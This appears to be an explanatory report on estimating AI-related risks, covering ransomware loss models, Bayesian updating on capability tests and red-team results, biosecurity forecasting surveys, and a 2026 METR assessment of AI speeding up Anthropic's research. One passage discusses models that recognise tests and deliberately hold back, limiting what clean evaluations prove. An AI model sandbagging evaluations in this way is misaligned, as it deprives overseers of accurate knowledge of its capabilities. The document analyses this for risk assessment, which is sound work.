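1. Analysts estimate the loss without useful AI. Say 100 groups each make 50 attempts a year. To succeed, a group has to get into the network (20%), run its software there (50%), spread to other machines (50%) and lock the files (80%). Each probability assumes that the previous step worked. Multiplied together they give 4%, or 200 successful attacks. At £500,000 each, the yearly loss is £100 million.
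2. Analysts choose a measure of AI's hacking skill. Murray and colleagues used two benchmarks: Cybench, with 40 puzzles from hacking contests, and BountyBench, with 40 real software flaws. They ranked the tasks by difficulty and described an AI system by the hardest task it could complete.
3. Experts estimate each factor again for attackers who have such a system. Suppose they expect 120 groups, 60 attempts each, a 30% chance of getting in, and damage of £550,000. The chance of success rises to 6%, and the expected loss to about £238 million.
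4. A computer repeats the multiplication many times with different values, to show how uncertain the result is.

The loss became 2.4 times as large, although none of the four factors rose by more than half. Analysts can work out how much each factor contributed by comparing the logarithms of the four growth ratios (new value divided by old). The higher chance that an attempt succeeds accounts for 47% of the change, the extra groups and the extra attempts for 21% each, and the higher damage for 11%. A government might conclude that it should help small companies keep intruders out before it spends more on catching new gangs.

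The fourth step needs a range as well as a best guess, so the experts also gave the lowest and highest values they found plausible, and their confidence that the truth lay between them. For quantities such as the number of groups, the model uses a distribution whose average is (lowest + 4 × best guess + highest)/6. If an expert's best guess is 120 groups and the plausible range is 80 to 400, the average is 160. In each run the computer takes all its values from one expert, so that a pessimist's estimate of one factor is not mixed with an optimist's estimate of another.

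Murray and colleagues found that the best AI of October 2025 raised the expected loss in seven of the nine scenarios, and that an AI able to do every benchmark task would raise it considerably further. No single factor drove the increase across all nine. In the ransomware model, the average loss estimated by the human experts was above the middle half of their range of outcomes because a few very bad outcomes pulled it up, as in the table of cyberattacks above.

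Only nine of the 43 experts the researchers approached took part, and they assessed only the ransomware scenario. For all nine scenarios, the researchers had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different cybersecurity experts. On the ransomware scenario, its probabilities were within 6% of the human estimates on average, but its figures for quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. In some comparisons, the humans estimated an increase in total risk more than ten times as large as the simulated experts did.

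In two scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large companies, current AI appeared to reduce the risk. The simulated experts argued that unreliable tools could hinder skilled attackers. They also tended to give narrower ranges than the original estimates, which removed some of the extreme outcomes and lowered the average. The apparent reduction may therefore be partly due to the method, and would be a poor reason to be less cautious.

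Anyone who uses the model now would have to enter newer benchmark scores. The model also assumes that attackers have full use of the AI, without safeguards, and neither benchmark tests the ability to deceive people, which is very important in phishing.

### The charge of false precision

Critics of such models object that a figure like £238 million looks like a measurement but is calculated from a series of guesses. SaferAI's own results support this objection, since two sets of estimates for the same scenario differed more than tenfold. Data are also scarce, because criminals do not publish how often they fail and victims keep quiet. If each of four factors could be wrong by a factor of two, and all the errors ran in the same direction, the total would be wrong by a factor of 16. Independent errors would partly cancel out, but the total would still typically be wrong by a factor of about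 four. A minister who sees only the final figure may therefore trust it more than the people who produced it do.

Murray and colleagues accept much of this and advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They publish them because precise figures help experts find out where they disagree. If one expert calls a risk "serious" and another calls it "moderate", they may not know whether they disagree about the number of criminals or the strength of companies' defences. But if they instead estimate 120 and 400 criminal groups, they can look for evidence of how many groups there are. Murray and colleagues also point to nuclear power and aviation, where risk assessment moved from descriptions to numbers over time.

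The reply justifies building the models, but their totals remain unreliable without failure records like the nuclear industry's. For now an official can reasonably use the models to compare defences, see which missing fact matters most, and estimate whether a loss is nearer to £10 million or £1 billion. The totals are too unreliable to support a law that takes effect at exactly £200 million.

Decisions about risk depend on guesses about probability even when nobody states a number. A government that spends £20 million a year to prevent a £1 billion accident has in effect judged the accident to be at least 2% likely each year. Rounding an estimate and giving a range guards against false precision better than leaving the number out. A minister learns more from "about 4%, and probably between 1% and 10%" than from "4.2%" or "unlikely".

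### Recording the estimate

The official who asked about hospitals in 2027 might get 2% from past attacks, 5% from a group of security experts, 4% from a forecasting panel and 6% from a model of the steps. The ordinary average is 4.3% and the geometric mean of the odds gives 3.9%. Both round to 4%, so the official can write that down. For the size of the harm, the official might record a 4% chance of losing at least £50 million and a 0.5% chance of losing at least £200 million.

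The record should also include the date, the four separate estimates, a range, and the main reason for each figure. Most importantly, it should list the evidence the estimates already take into account. If the experts had seen the latest test of open-weight models when they said 5%, anyone who raises the figure next month because of that test will count it twice.

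## Revising the estimates when evidence arrives

The official who recorded a 4% chance that a cyberattack will cost a large British hospital at least £50 million in 2027 will soon receive new evidence, perhaps a test of the latest model's hacking skill. The official must then decide how far to move the 4%. Bayes' rule gives the answer once someone has estimated how probable the evidence would be if the model were dangerous and if it were not.

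### Bayes' rule in odds form

Let H be the hypothesis that a model has a dangerous capability, and E the evidence, here a clean result on a test for it. P(H | E) means the probability of H given E. There are two ways to calculate the chance that H and E are both true, one starting from the evidence and one from the hypothesis, and they have to agree:

P(E) × P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H)

The same equation holds for "not H", the hypothesis that the model lacks the capability. Dividing the first equation by the second removes P(E) and leaves:

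P(H | E) / P(not H | E) = [P(H) / P(not H)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | not H)]

The left side is the odds on H after the evidence. It equals the odds before the evidence, which come from the prior (first bracket), multiplied by the likelihood ratio (second bracket). A ratio above one raises the probability of H, a ratio below one lowers it, and a ratio of one leaves it unchanged.

Suppose the official thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model can break into a hospital's network unaided, which is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. The model is then tested and gets a clean result, meaning the testers find no sign of the capability. A clean result occurs 95% of the time for a model without the capability, but also 40% of the time for a model with it, because the testers fail to draw the capability out. The likelihood ratio of a clean result is therefore 0.4/0.95, or about 0.42. Multiplying the odds by this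 ratio lowers them to about 0.105, which is a probability of about 9.5%.

Counting gives the same answer. Of 1,000 such models, 200 would have the capability, and 80 of those would get a clean result. Of the 800 models without it, 760 would also get a clean result. So 80 of the 840 clean results would come from dangerous models.

The test can miss more often if elicitation is weak or the model recognises that it is being tested. If the miss rate is really 80% rather than 40%, the likelihood ratio is 0.84 and a negative result lowers the probability only to about 17%.

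| Chance that the test misses the capability | Chance of a clean result | Probability after a clean result | Probability after an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 84% | 9.5% | 75% |
| 80% | 92% | 17% | 50% |

An alarm from the weaker test also means less, because false alarms stay as common while true ones become rarer.

The official still has to use the new probability of the capability to update the risk to the hospital. Suppose the 4% estimate combined a 10% chance of the attack if the model has the capability with a 2.5% chance if it does not (0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2.5%). After a clean result on the better test, the risk falls to 3.2%, and after an alarm it rises to 8.1%. The clean result halved the probability of the capability but cut the risk to the hospital by only a fifth, because much of that risk does not depend on this model.

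Analysts call a diagram of many such links a Bayesian network. These networks make it easier to add new evidence about one part and so reduce the uncertainty in the overall risk, according to *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025). Like scenarios broken into steps, they can also cover events that have never happened, according to *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026). However, someone still has to supply figures like the 10% and the 2.5%.

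### Clean results and rare harms

Many safety tests send a model hundreds of harmful requests and count how often it gives a harmful answer. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, worked out how much a clean sheet on such a test is worth. Kaur compared two hypotheses, that the model gives harmful answers at some worrying rate p, and that it gives them at half that rate. After n requests without a harmful answer, the likelihood ratio for the worrying rate is:

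[(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]^n

The table applies this to 520 requests, the number in a public test called AdvBench, for an official who starts with a 20% probability that the worrying rate is the true one.

| Worrying rate | Likelihood ratio of a clean sheet | Probability after a clean sheet | Probability after exactly one harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.07 | 1.8% | 3.5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.77 | 16% | 28% |
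| 1 in 10,000 | 0.97 | 19.6% | 33% |

A test that finds no harmful answers is strong evidence against a common harm but almost no evidence against a rare one. In the top row, finding only one harmful answer is still reassuring, because we would expect about five from a model with the worrying rate.

More requests help, but the number needed grows as the harm gets rarer. Cutting the odds tenfold takes 458 requests at a rate of 1 in 100 and about 46,000 at 1 in 10,000. Kaur calculates that with a limit of 100,000 requests, even a clean result could not halve the odds once the worrying rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. These figures also assume that the requests are roughly independent, and a list of similar requests would not meet that assumption.

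Skilled testers can do much better. Suppose an expert's attack would succeed against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. One failed attack then has a likelihood ratio of 0.11, which is as much evidence as about 4,400 clean requests at a rate of 1 in 1,000. If the same attack succeeded against 85% of acceptable models, the ratio would be only 0.67. An official should therefore ask how often an attack works on models already considered safe, because the success rate against dangerous models is 90% in both cases.

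### Counting related results as independent

Likelihood ratios can be multiplied only if the results are independent given the hypothesis. Suppose a company reports five clean results for the model with the 20% prior. Multiplying the odds by 0.42 five times would lower the probability to 0.3%. But if all five tests used the same tools, the later tests would probably miss a capability that the first one missed. If each later test has a 90% chance of missing what the earlier ones missed, its likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.95, or 0.95. The probability after all five is then 7.8%, more than 20 times the figure that assumed independence.

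The worst case is a model that recognises tests and holds back. Kaur points out that if all the results depend on the model's single decision whether to hold back, together they give no more information than that decision would. Suppose the official thinks 30% of models with the capability would hide it in every test. The combined likelihood ratio then cannot fall below 0.3, and the probability cannot fall below about 7%, however many tests the company runs.

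Forecasts can also share sources. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced a dashboard on which four leading AI models regularly estimate the chance of various disasters. In September their forecasts of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%, with a median of 6%. The four models have probably learned from much of the same text, including published forecasts by experts. An official who has already used the institute's expert panel should not count the dashboard as a fully separate opinion.

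To avoid double counting, the official can ask how surprising each new result is given the results already in the record. After four clean results, a fifth from the same tools is expected even if the model is dangerous, so it should hardly change the estimate.

### Why expected revisions average to zero

Before the official's first test, the chance of a clean result was 84% and the chance of an alarm was 16%. The average of the two possible new probabilities, weighted by those chances, is the old one:

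0.84 × 9.5% + 0.16 × 75% = 20%

A risk estimate should already account for every result that future evidence might bring, weighted by its probability. An official who expects next month's test to raise the estimate on balance should therefore raise it today.

If a clean test result lowers the estimated risk, an alarm from the same test has to raise it. A company that would dismiss an alarm as a flaw in the test therefore has no grounds to be reassured by a clean result.

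The AI forecasters on the institute's dashboard currently put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2030 at 0.47%. They would raise it 1.42-fold, to about 0.67%, if the best model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index in March 2027 were at the 75th percentile of what they expected. Scores below their expectations should then lower it. The 1.42 deserves some caution, because AI forecasters seem to be weaker at conditional questions than at ordinary ones. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters did significantly worse on conditional questions in a test about a year earlier, and that in November experts still ranked them below the best human forecasters.

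Revisions can average to zero even when most of them go in the same direction. The official's test produces about five clean results for every alarm, so most revisions will be modest reductions, with an occasional large increase. A long run of small reductions therefore doesn't prove that the first estimate was too high.

### What quiet years show

For a rare disaster, the small reductions come from years in which nothing happens. The formula (k + 1)/(n + 2) for k events in n years contains a hidden prior worth one event in two years. That is far too high for a major epidemic that people cause. A prior worth one event in 333 years changes the formula to:

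(k + 1)/(n + 333)

With no data, this gives 1/333, or 0.30%. After ten years without an event, the estimate falls to 1/343, or 0.29%, and after a hundred it is still 0.23%. One event within the ten years would double the estimate to 0.58%.

A decade without an event is only weak evidence against a higher risk. If the true risk is 0.3% a year, the chance of ten years without an event is 97%. If the risk is ten times as high, the chance is still 74%, which gives a likelihood ratio of 0.76. A minister who points to the absence of an AI-assisted epidemic since 2022 has even weaker evidence, because the period is shorter.

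The weight given to a quiet decade should also depend on how firmly the official held the prior. If the 0.30% estimate was a loose guess, equivalent to having seen a tenth of an event in 33 years, the official would lower it to 0.23% after the same ten years. The official should therefore record how much past experience the estimate is equivalent to.

### The 2025 survey on biological risk

Officials learn little by waiting for disasters, so they need to know what earlier signs would mean. One method is to ask experts in advance how a given test result would change their estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a 2025 survey of this kind. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, and 22 forecasters with strong records, to estimate the chance that people would cause an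 epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028. It then asked for the same estimate if AI models had reached certain test scores by early 2026, and if new safeguards were in place.

| What forecasters assumed | Median expert's risk for 2028 |
|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
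| The same, with safeguards on AI models and on orders for genetic material | 0.4% |

The 22 forecasters gave similar answers. The safeguards were to keep the best models closed and resistant to attempts to get round their rules, and to require by law that suppliers of synthetic genetic material screen their customers and orders. The experts thought these measures would remove most of the extra risk. That forecast does not apply if anyone can download a capable model, because the experts assumed that nobody could.

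The two highest medians are in an odd order. The median was slightly lower if half of all non-experts could make a virus than it was for a high score on a written test, though the first should be at least as alarming. The difference is small and the questions were separate, so the safest reading is that the experts expected either development to raise the risk roughly four- or fivefold.

In the full study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median respondent did not expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030. The institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, then ran the comparison and found that OpenAI's o3 model had already matched them by April 2025. The institute thought AI had probably reached another of the scores too.

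### Whether the survey's figures fit together

Anyone who holds both the 0.3% and the 1.5% has also committed to a view on how soon AI would reach the score. Let c be the chance that it does so in time, and x the risk if it does not. Then:

0.3% = c × 1.5% + (1 − c) × x

Since x cannot be negative, c can be at most 0.3/1.5, or 20%. If x is 0.1%, c is 14%. Someone who gave 0.3% and 1.5% but thought the score more likely than not would contradict themselves and should change at least one of the figures.

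Medians across a group need not obey this rule. Each of these three invented experts is consistent, apart from rounding:

| | Chance of the score | Risk with the score | Risk without it | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 50% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Second expert | 5% | 1.5% | 0.03% | 0.1% |
| Third expert | 60% | 3% | 0.5% | 2% |
| Median | 50% | 1.5% | 0.1% | 0.3% |

The medians match the survey's 0.3% and 1.5%, but the median chance of the score is 50%, above the 20% limit. An official needs each member's answers to check a panel for contradictions.

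When AI reaches the score, each of the three experts should move to the figure in the second column, and the median should become 1.5%. In the real case, the median apparently did not rise. The institute surveyed a different group some months after o3 had matched the virologists, and the median for 2028 was again 0.3%, even though the new question also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion of damage.

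The new group may have been less worried from the start, or its members may have expected safeguards to work. The early result may also have changed what people thought of the test. When AI reaches a score five years ahead of expectations, it may be more capable than people believed, or the score may require less capability than they believed. Both explanations deserve some weight. An expert who gives weight to the second explanation can reasonably stay below 1.5%, but should give that reason, because otherwise the original conditional forecast made no difference.

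The 1.5% estimate describes a world in which AI matched virologists by early 2026. Such a world was likely to be one of rapid AI progress in general, with other dangers, so the extra 1.2 percentage points of risk need not come from the score itself. Alexander gives the example of asking whether the economy will be bad if the Democrats win an election. The answer may be yes because a bad economy helps them win. A government that kept models from passing this one test would therefore not necessarily bring the risk back to 0.3%.

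### Revisions planned before a laboratory trial

The second group was recruited to predict more direct evidence. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading AI models, and compared their success at a series of laboratory tasks over eight weeks. Before the results were out, Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked the group of 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the results and to record how different outcomes would change their estimates of the risk of a major outbreak.

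Writing revisions down beforehand stops people from dismissing a result because they dislike it. The forecasters' median estimate of the risk would rise from 0.3% to 0.7% if a repeat of the trial with newer models found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it. If half succeeded with AI, the median would be 1.3%. The forecasters thus treated the trial as relevant but far from decisive, since finding that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed would only about double their estimate.

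| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median prediction of success | 12% | 27% |
| Actual success | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The trial found no significant difference. Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Among the 15 who had predicted the trial's result best, the median fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

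A drop of a third looks reasonable, because the question covered accidents as well as attacks, and trained scientists could cause either without AI. If two-thirds of someone's 0.3% estimate came from risks other than novices using AI, the estimate would fall only to 0.2%, even with proof that AI gave novices no help.

The trial fell well short of such proof. Only nine people succeeded, five without AI and four with it. Hong and colleagues put the success rate with AI at 0.79 times the rate without, but their 95% interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62. Likelihood ratios show that the trial is strong evidence against a large effect but weak evidence against a moderate one. Using the unaided success rate that best fits each hypothesis, the results are about 40 times less probable if AI makes novices five times as likely to succeed than if it has no effect, but only about 2.5 times less probable if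 AI doubles their success rate.

Hong and colleagues also pooled all the tasks in an unplanned analysis. It suggested that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Given this result, someone who had thought AI useless to novices could reasonably raise their estimate, while someone who had expected success to double could reasonably lower theirs.

In the first survey, the middle half of the forecasts ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. The range was much narrower in the second survey, but by then the forecasters had seen each other's answers as well as the results. Part of the agreement may therefore come from forecasters copying one another, which is not evidence about the risk.

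The trial's evidence is also becoming dated. The novices used models from mid-2025, and the results came out in February 2026. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) notes that such trials can take months while models advance from week to week. It proposes forecasting how much newer models would help by combining existing trials with the benchmarks that best predict their outcomes. That would be quicker than running a new trial every time, but benchmarks had already misled people in this case, because models that matched virologists on a test gave novices no clear advantage in the laboratory. The forecasters expected success with AI to reach only 7% in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030. Until someone repeats the trial, an official should treat the 2025 result as good evidence about that year's models but weaker evidence about current ones, with a likelihood ratio closer to one.

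### Revising the size of the harm separately

Evidence can change the estimate of how bad an event would be without changing the estimate of how likely it is. For hospitals, the official recorded a 4% chance of losing at least £50 million and a 0.5% chance of losing at least £200 million. These estimates imply that one in eight attacks causing a loss of at least £50 million would cause a loss of at least £200 million.

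Suppose four such attacks then happen in comparable countries. The official expected about that many, so the 4% estimate stays the same. But two of the four cost more than £200 million, because the intruders spread to neighbouring hospitals. If the official's earlier estimate of one in eight gets as much weight as eight past attacks, the new share of attacks that cost this much is (1 + 2)/(8 + 4), or one in four, and the chance of losing at least £200 million doubles to 1%.

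| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of losing at least £50 million | 4% | 4% |
| Chance of losing at least £200 million | 0.5% | 1% |
| Expected yearly loss | £5.5 million | £7 million |

The last row assumes that losses between the thresholds average £100 million and larger ones £400 million. The right response is probably to keep hospitals' networks separate, which would do little to prevent the first break-in but would limit the damage. An official who tracked only the 4% would see no reason to act.

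Such changes are easy to enter in a model that multiplies the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage, because each piece of evidence applies to one factor. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates the chance of an epidemic separately from the expected deaths and costs. In one scenario, AI raises the share of science graduates able to make a virus like influenza by ten percentage points and also helps them plan an attack. The paper estimates that the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might then rise from 0.15% to 1.0%.

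Forecasts that use a threshold can blur the distinction between how likely an epidemic is and how large it would be. The institute's 2025 survey covered the chance that someone starts an epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. Faster vaccine production would lower that chance by limiting deaths, without changing the chance that someone starts an epidemic. If the forecast falls from 0.3% to 0.2%, forecasters could expect fewer epidemics or smaller ones. The institute's new dashboard partly avoids this problem by including forecasts for several levels of harm. If only the forecasts for the highest levels change, forecasters have probably revised their view of how large epidemics would be.

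### When the likelihoods are doubtful

All these calculations depend on the chance that a test would miss the danger if it were real, which is usually their least certain number. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a joint statement by AI experts, concludes that current tests generally cannot rule out a given harmful capability. An official should therefore be suspicious of any calculation that puts this chance close to zero.

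Results from past models help estimate the true miss rate. Suppose ten older models turned out to have a certain skill, and the first round of tests had missed it in four of them. The best guess for the miss rate is 40%, but with so few cases the 95% interval runs from about 12% to 74%. If the official's starting probability was 20%, a clean result lowers it to between 3% and 16%. The official should report that range along with the central estimate of 10%.

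If a single number is necessary, the official should average the likelihoods before applying Bayes' rule. If miss rates of 40% and 80% seem equally plausible, the average is 60%, and a clean result lowers the probability from 20% to about 14%. Repeated tests need more care because the same unknown miss rate applies to all of them. Five clean results would lower the probability from 20% to 2.5% if every test independently missed the capability 60% of the time. If the true rate is instead either 40% or 80%, they lower it only to 5.2%, because a run of clean results also makes it more likely that the miss rate is 80%.

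The official can often avoid estimating the test's exact miss rate by working backwards from the decision. Suppose the health department will pay for extra protection if the probability of the capability is above 15%. After a clean result, the probability stays above 15% only if the test misses more than 67% of dangerous models. The official can then ask the evaluators whether the test misses that many, which is easier to answer than exactly how many it misses.

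Long arguments for safety need the same scrutiny as single tests. Companies sometimes present a safety case, a structured argument that a model's risk is acceptable. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) examined a fragment of a safety case about hacking that had seven parts, all of which had to be true. If the parts were independent, a reader would have to be 99.3% confident in each to be 95% confident in the whole. A reader who was 95% confident in each could be only 70% confident in the whole. The researchers doubted that anyone could justify such high figures for parts that involve predictions, though they noted that several separate arguments for the same claim might justify more confidence than a single chain of argument.

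Software can recalculate estimates whenever new data arrive, but the estimates remain uncertain. *CENTRY* (2026) proposes a system that continually updates estimates of an AI system's hidden state, with separate risk ratings for its data, hardware and model. Each rating runs from 0 to 1, and the formula that produces it needs calibrating for every application. Until then, a rise from 0.3 to 0.4 reflects a change in the evidence, but neither number can be read as a probability of harm.

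Whatever the method, the official should write the assumed miss rate next to the new estimate, for example "about 10%, or 17% if the test misses four dangerous models in five". If the evaluators later find that their test was worse than they thought, anyone can redo the calculation without guessing what the official had assumed.

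## A worked case from autumn 2026: AI speeding up AI research

On 5 November 2026 METR published an estimate of how much faster Anthropic was improving its models than before, and how much AI had contributed to the change. Faster research would bring dangerous capabilities sooner and leave governments less time to prepare. In a May review, METR (2026) had criticised Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it. In November METR tried to measure whether this was happening.

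### How METR collected the evidence

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, for about as many hours as two and a half full-time people. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. The benchmark data included scores for models that Anthropic had not released. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) explains that METR dated these models by the day most employees could use them, which avoids the delay in public measurements.

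METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself, and Anthropic could refuse individual requests. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between capabilities and safety. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

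Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and tell readers which of them depended on redacted material. Bot Mutiny reports that this material includes estimates of progress in algorithms and details of what might slow research down. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the redacted material could show other companies how to go faster.

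The hidden evidence may not be decisive. METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure what to make of it.

### A pace about twice as fast

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the pace were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one.

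The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which METR found had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how difficult the test questions were, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. Including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggested that this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'.

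Anthropic's public models alone are consistent with a single jump, at Claude Mythos Preview, and no lasting change of pace. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggested that the jump might be temporary if Anthropic had simply used more computing power than usual to train a larger model. The unreleased models' scores kept rising quickly afterwards, which counts against this explanation. But there may have been both a jump and a faster trend. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted METR's data and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as before also fit the data well.

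### How much of the acceleration AI caused

METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but called this judgement substantially uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought factors other than AI had probably played a large role in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, but with AI they tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

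The acceleration that Epoch AI found in 2024 coincided with the rise of reasoning models, so a change of pace alone is weak evidence that AI is doing the research. METR attributes faster progress to AI largely on the basis of evidence that the public cannot see.

If AI caused 80% of a doubling in the pace of progress, measured in logarithms, it made progress about 1.7 times as fast (2^0.8). Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) also arrived at 1.7 in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*.

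### Anthropic's "dramatic acceleration" threshold

Anthropic's safety policy of July 2026 has a threshold for dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. Cotra summarises its two conditions:

1. Anthropic observes or expects overall progress to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research.
2. The increase is plausibly due to AI automating research, and not to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

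In a public report in August, Anthropic estimated that AI was speeding up its research less than twofold. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and it considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In early November, Anthropic said in a filing for its planned share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

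Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold in its policy. METR's figures make that plausible but don't settle it, because the policy compares progress with the fastest earlier rate, and METR warned that its own comparison period may have been unusually slow for Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

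### From a doubled pace to a tenfold gain in labour

Cotra, who did not work on the assessment or see the unredacted version, argued that AI must be speeding up Anthropic's researchers by much more than a factor of two. The argument has three steps:

1. Models improve through more training compute and through better software, which gets more out of the same compute. Growth in training compute has not sped up, so software has to supply the whole increase. If software had supplied two-thirds of earlier progress, it would have to improve 2.5 times as fast to double the total. Cotra allows for uncertainty with a range of two to three.
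2. Improving software takes researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally and that AI has increased only the labour. Progress then grows with the square root of labour, so labour has to rise by the square of two to three, or four to nine times.
3. Researchers use up the easy ideas first. Faster progress uses them up sooner, so AI has to help more and more just to keep up the new pace. After several months of this, Cotra puts the necessary gain at about tenfold, while accepting that it could be substantially more or less.

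A tenfold gain here means each researcher does ten days' work in one day. Cotra points out that this is worth more than giving each researcher nine colleagues, because a team of ten does less than ten times as much valuable work per hour as one person.

The first two steps can be written as:

software speed-up = 1 + (r − 1)/s

labour speed-up = (software speed-up ÷ k^(1 − a))^(1/a)

Here r is how many times faster overall progress has become, s is the share of earlier progress that came from software, a is the weight of labour in research, and k is the computing power for experiments divided by what it would have been on the old trend. The first row of the table uses r = 2, s = 2/3, a = 0.5 and k = 1. Each later row changes one of these values.

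| Assumption changed | Software speed-up | Labour speed-up before the third step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 | 6.3 |
| Overall progress is 1.3 times as fast | 1.45 | 2.1 |
| Overall progress is 3 times as fast | 4 | 16 |
| AI made progress 1.7 times as fast, and other causes did the rest | 2.05 | 4.2 |
| Software supplied half of earlier progress | 3 | 9 |
| Labour has a weight of 0.7 | 2.5 | 3.7 |
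| Labour has a weight of 0.3 | 2.5 | 21 |
| Computing power for experiments is twice its old trend | 2.5 | 3.1 |

The third step raises every figure. If the remaining ideas take 1.6 times as much labour as before, for instance, 6.3 becomes 10.

Cotra notes that the tenfold estimate agrees well with the 12-fold gain that Anthropic's staff reported. This is weak confirmation, since almost any answer from two to 20 would have fit the table. The staff were answering informal emoji polls, which METR treated as very loose evidence. People also tend to report larger gains in speed than in the value of their work. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, respondents reported a median threefold gain in speed but only a 1.4- to twofold gain in value. Scaling down the 12 in the same proportion would give about six to eight.

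Even the lower figures would surprise some experts. In April, when Anthropic described a fourfold gain from Claude Mythos Preview, Ryan Greenblatt thought it very unlikely that the gain was real. He said then, in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, that a real fourfold gain would lead to a radically earlier forecast for advanced AI. Five of the eight rows are above that level.

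### Earlier automation and runaway acceleration

Many readers took the assessment as evidence that AI would soon improve itself faster and faster. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) separated the question of how soon AI will fully automate AI research from the question of whether progress will then keep accelerating until it produces superintelligence (AI far more capable than people).

Davidson moved the estimated date of full automation much earlier, because AI was already better at research than Davidson had realised and was improving faster.

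Davidson revised the chance of runaway acceleration only moderately, because such acceleration depends on a loop with three links. More capable AI has to supply more research labour, the labour has to increase total research effort, and the effort has to make AI more capable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that these links multiply an improvement by 2, 0.5 and 0.8. The product is 0.8, so each round is a fifth smaller than the last and the acceleration dies out. If the first multiplier turns out to be 3 instead of 2, the product is 1.2 and each round is larger than the last.

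METR's findings are mostly evidence about that link, which Davidson now considers much stronger than before. They provide less evidence about whether extra labour keeps adding to total effort. If AI labour doubled the pace without extra computing power, shortages of computing power must be a looser limit than some economists had argued, but they could still hold back progress later. Some new algorithms may also work only in larger training runs, so researchers could not benefit from them until they had more chips.

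Forecasters who doubt that AI caused the speed-up still need to revise their estimates. Davidson points out that if research effort grew no faster than before, the same effort must have produced more progress, which strengthens the link from effort to capability. This doesn't apply if extra computing power for research caused the speed-up, because Davidson asks whether the loop would accelerate with computing power held fixed.

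### Why some people revised less

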